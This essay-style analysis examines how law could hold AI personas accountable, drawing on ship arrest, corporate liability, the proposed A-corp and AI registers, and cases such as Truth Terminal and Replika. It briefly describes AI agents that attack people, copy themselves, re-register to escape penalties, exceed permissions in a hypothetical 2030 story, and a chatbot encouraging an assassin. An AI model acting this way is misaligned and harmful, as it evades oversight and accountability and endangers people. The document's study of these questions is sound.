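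*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains why members of one Reddit forum for people with AI partners may feel a model's retirement as a death. A companion's character depends on both the record of its user's conversations and the particular model that responds to it. The user can keep the record, but another model may respond to it quite differently. Some GPT-4o users tried to rebuild their companions on rival models anyway, or on versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI still sold to software developers.

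OpenAI succeeded because it controlled the model and wanted to withdraw it. A government that ordered a popular persona's withdrawal against the developer's wishes would face the same petitions, from voters. Leibo and colleagues expect users' attachment to personas to turn into political demands to protect AI systems, and note that developers have commercial reasons to encourage it. They suggest pairing any concession to attached users with limits on manipulation. Otherwise a developer could make a persona hard to withdraw by designing it so that people depend on it.

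Withdrawing a model stops a persona only if the persona relies on that model. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, switched between models from several companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also warns of unregistered agents that can copy themselves. Seizing one computer may not stop a persona that can do this, just as burning one copy of a pamphlet does not remove the others.

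### Arresting a ship, suing a company

Maritime law has a remedy for an owner who is out of reach. Suppose a supplier in Singapore sells fuel to a cargo ship and never gets paid, and the owner is a shell company on the other side of the world. When the ship next calls at Singapore, the supplier can ask the court there to arrest it. An officer serves the papers on board, and the ship has to stay. Usually the owner or an insurer soon offers a guarantee to get the ship released, because an idle ship loses money every day. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay creditors from the proceeds.

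Owners can lose property even if they have done nothing wrong. In 1840 the captain of an American brig, the *Malek Adhel*, attacked several ships without the owners' knowledge. In *Harmony v. United States* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owners lost the brig but kept the cargo. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treated the vessel "as the offender".

Arresting a ship works because it is worth a lot, has to enter ports and can be in only one port at a time. The creditor needs a valuable asset, a known location and a court with power over that location, but does not need to find the owner.

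A company cannot be physically seized like a ship, so the law gives it a registered name, an address for legal papers and property of its own. It remains the same defendant even after all its shareholders and employees have changed, and, like The Economist, it can pay damages for an unsigned article. But a company with little property can pay little. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a New York taxi found that the company that owned it had only two cabs and the minimum insurance of 10,000 dollars. He alleged that William Carlton owned shares in ten such companies. The state's highest court said that minimal insurance was not enough to make Carlton pay personally, but it let the man file a stronger complaint.

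### Algorithmic corporations

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI agents a legal form modelled on the company. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets an AI agent improve the home's slow internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

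Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means tracing each AI act to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They consider thin identity necessary but insufficient, because people cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. For comparison, if a Walmart employee murders someone, a court may hold Walmart liable, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime.

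Penalties deter only if they reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where people always blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each is happy whenever either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did. Ten copies of an AI persona raise the same problem because outsiders can't easily tell whether the copies share one goal or compete.

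The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner gives one AI manager a secret digital key, and any act signed with that key legally counts as the A-corp's. The manager can give other agents limited permissions, such as reading messages without spending money, or spending up to 100 dollars. A public registry lists each A-corp and the codes for checking its signatures. A bank could verify an agent in milliseconds, and investigators could later trace a signature to the manager and the owner.

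The registry provides most of what thin identity requires. If "Jessica Foster" had been an A-corp, a cheated subscriber could have sued it, claimed a share of its income and looked for the owner in the registry. If the owner died, the A-corp would presumably pass to their heirs like any other company, so the persona would still have an owner.

Thick identity is meant to emerge from self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp that commits a wrong can lose both. The manager therefore has reason to share its key only with agents that want the same things. Managers that choose badly will waste their A-corps' money, and those A-corps will fail. Each survivor should act like a single agent with consistent goals, so a court can punish it without knowing how many AI systems it contains.

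This argument suits an AI that runs a warehouse for years better than a persona built for one election. A persona whose only goal is to defeat a candidate may lose nothing it needs if it goes bankrupt the day after the vote. The rule about keys is also harsh, because Arbel and colleagues allow no defence that an agent misused its permissions. Someone who stole the key could presumably ruin an honest persona's company.

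They are also less clear about who would see the owners' names. They want owners to disclose themselves and changes of ownership to go on public record. Yet they compare the certificate to a credit card, which a shop can check while the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless a legal order requires disclosure. Only the confidential system could suit the Venezuelan reporters who hid behind AI presenters, and only if Venezuelan officials had no power over whoever kept the records.

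### Duties for an AI that nobody owns

An A-corp starts with a human owner. Leibo and colleagues are more concerned with an AI that pays for its own servers and whose owner has died or hidden behind anonymous companies. They consider requiring every AI to have a human sponsor, but think this rule fails in such cases.

They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and reassemble for a purpose. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person because the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor, without claiming that the river was conscious. The river's bundle consists largely of duties other people owe it, while a ship's consists largely of liabilities. An ownerless AI, like a ship, could be sued and penalized without having a vote or anyone believing it has feelings.

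Leibo and colleagues propose a register for such AIs. An AI's registered title would represent its right to operate in the economy, and a court could revoke that title. Other registered agents would then refuse to deal with the AI, and model providers would refuse to run it. Leibo and colleagues compare this with medieval outlawry, which withdrew the law's protection from a person.

The obvious way to escape a penalty is to copy the AI and register the copy under a new name, as directors sometimes abandon a company's debts and reopen under another name. Humans can't easily do the same because they can't easily change their bodies and friends, so Leibo and colleagues want rules that make it harder for AIs. The register would record which AI created which. New agents descended from a punished one might start on probation, or need an established organisation to vouch for them. This resembles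 the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms, but with the extra burden aimed at suspicious newcomers.

However, a court can cancel a title only if somebody, usually the owner, has registered the AI. The proposal therefore works best for a persona that was properly registered and later lost its owner. A persona built to be untraceable would have no title to cancel. The plan also assumes that model suppliers will check the register, which doesn't help if the persona runs on its own copy of an open model.

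### What could a court take from Truth Terminal?

Truth Terminal comes closer than most personas to having property. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander who experiments with AI, put the persona on X in 2024, where it posted crude jokes and asked for money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it 50,000 dollars in bitcoin. That October a stranger launched a cryptocurrency token, Goatseus Maximus, based on one of its jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the token, whose total value passed a billion dollars and then fell by more than half. Admirers sent tokens to a wallet associated with the persona, and the holdings came to be worth more than a million dollars on paper. Ayrey later set up a non-profit organisation to hold the persona's assets until the law lets an AI own them.

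Suppose that Truth Terminal recommended a fraudulent token and its followers lost their savings. X could suspend the account. A court could also order the account sold, as courts do with ships, but the buyer might use the followers' trust in Truth Terminal for another fraud. Seizing the model would achieve little, because Truth Terminal was developed from one that anyone can download. The remaining target is its cryptocurrency. Some dollar-linked coins have an issuer who can freeze them, but bitcoin has none, so a court needs the private key or a person who holds it. The court would also have to sell any joke tokens quickly, since they may be worth very little once the persona they are based on is in court.

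At present Ayrey would notice a lawsuit, and a court with power over him or his organisation could order them to hand over the money, as in any ordinary case against people. If they were gone, the summons might reach only the program, as one reply among thousands, and nobody would appear to defend the case. The victims could win a judgment and see the coins on the public ledger but be unable to move them. The company renting out the server might be the first to notice, when the police arrived or the payments stopped. The key to the coins might be on one of its machines, if it knew which one to check. An ownerless persona is therefore most like a ship when it keeps its money and its program on one computer in a country with a working court.

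### Shields, empty treasuries and agents that never register

Treating an AI persona as a legal person could protect people who ought to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, as Blycha and colleagues note, but a law that made chatbots legal persons could revive it.

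Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corp owners would still lose whatever they had invested. Courts could pursue them personally if they kept the A-corp short of money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or told it to do wrong. A negligent developer could not use an A-corp to escape liability either. Where no human could have prevented the harm, they argue, making one pay deters nobody, and limited liability would encourage people to register. They are willing to remove the limit if experience shows that it protects too much. This reply is convincing about deterrence but less so about compensation, since the victim has lost just as much whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm.

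*Walkovszky* shows why owners' personal liability may be a weak safeguard. Someone could run twenty personas through twenty A-corps with almost no assets, much as Carlton allegedly divided his taxis among separate companies. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to avoid poorly funded A-corps, and think registration costs will discourage people from creating thousands. But they acknowledge that strangers, such as accident victims, don't choose whom they deal with. A doctor slandered by a persona would likewise have had no chance to check the A-corp's finances beforehand.

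Leibo and colleagues take a better answer from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, for doing business, and creditors could claim up to its value. An AI could likewise be required to deposit capital or buy insurance before it starts. The amount would be hard to set, because a sum large enough to compensate for a ruined reputation would stop many ordinary people from running a harmless character. Friedman and Resnick saw the same problem in charging for new names. A requirement that grew with a persona's audience or earnings would be fairer, though a new persona whose first post went viral would have little set aside.

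In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) doubts that holding AI agents themselves responsible is practical. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." He later broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Krook thinks a human who had similarly encouraged him would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the law regards AI as having neither personhood nor a guilty mind. Making Sarai a legal person would have changed little, because Sarai had no money or followers to lose. Krook would instead extend the liability of users and developers.

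The remaining objection is that the worst personas will never register. Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary registration would fail, partly because some platforms would prefer not to ask questions. They propose requiring agents that take significant public actions to register, and requiring businesses and platforms to check that they have. Businesses and platforms that failed to check could share the liability, and unregistered agents would lose access to ordinary finance. They predict that unregistered agents would also struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

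That pressure is much weaker on a persona that only writes. A single home computer can run an open model and produce more posts in a day than a newspaper, and a hidden operator can pay the electricity bill. But the persona needs readers, and most of them are on a few large platforms. Blycha and colleagues also propose a register, but theirs would record each AI as an object tied to an identified person or company, without making the AI a legal person. Under either system, a court could seize little from an unregistered persona, and the court's most effective order would be to tell the platforms not to carry it.
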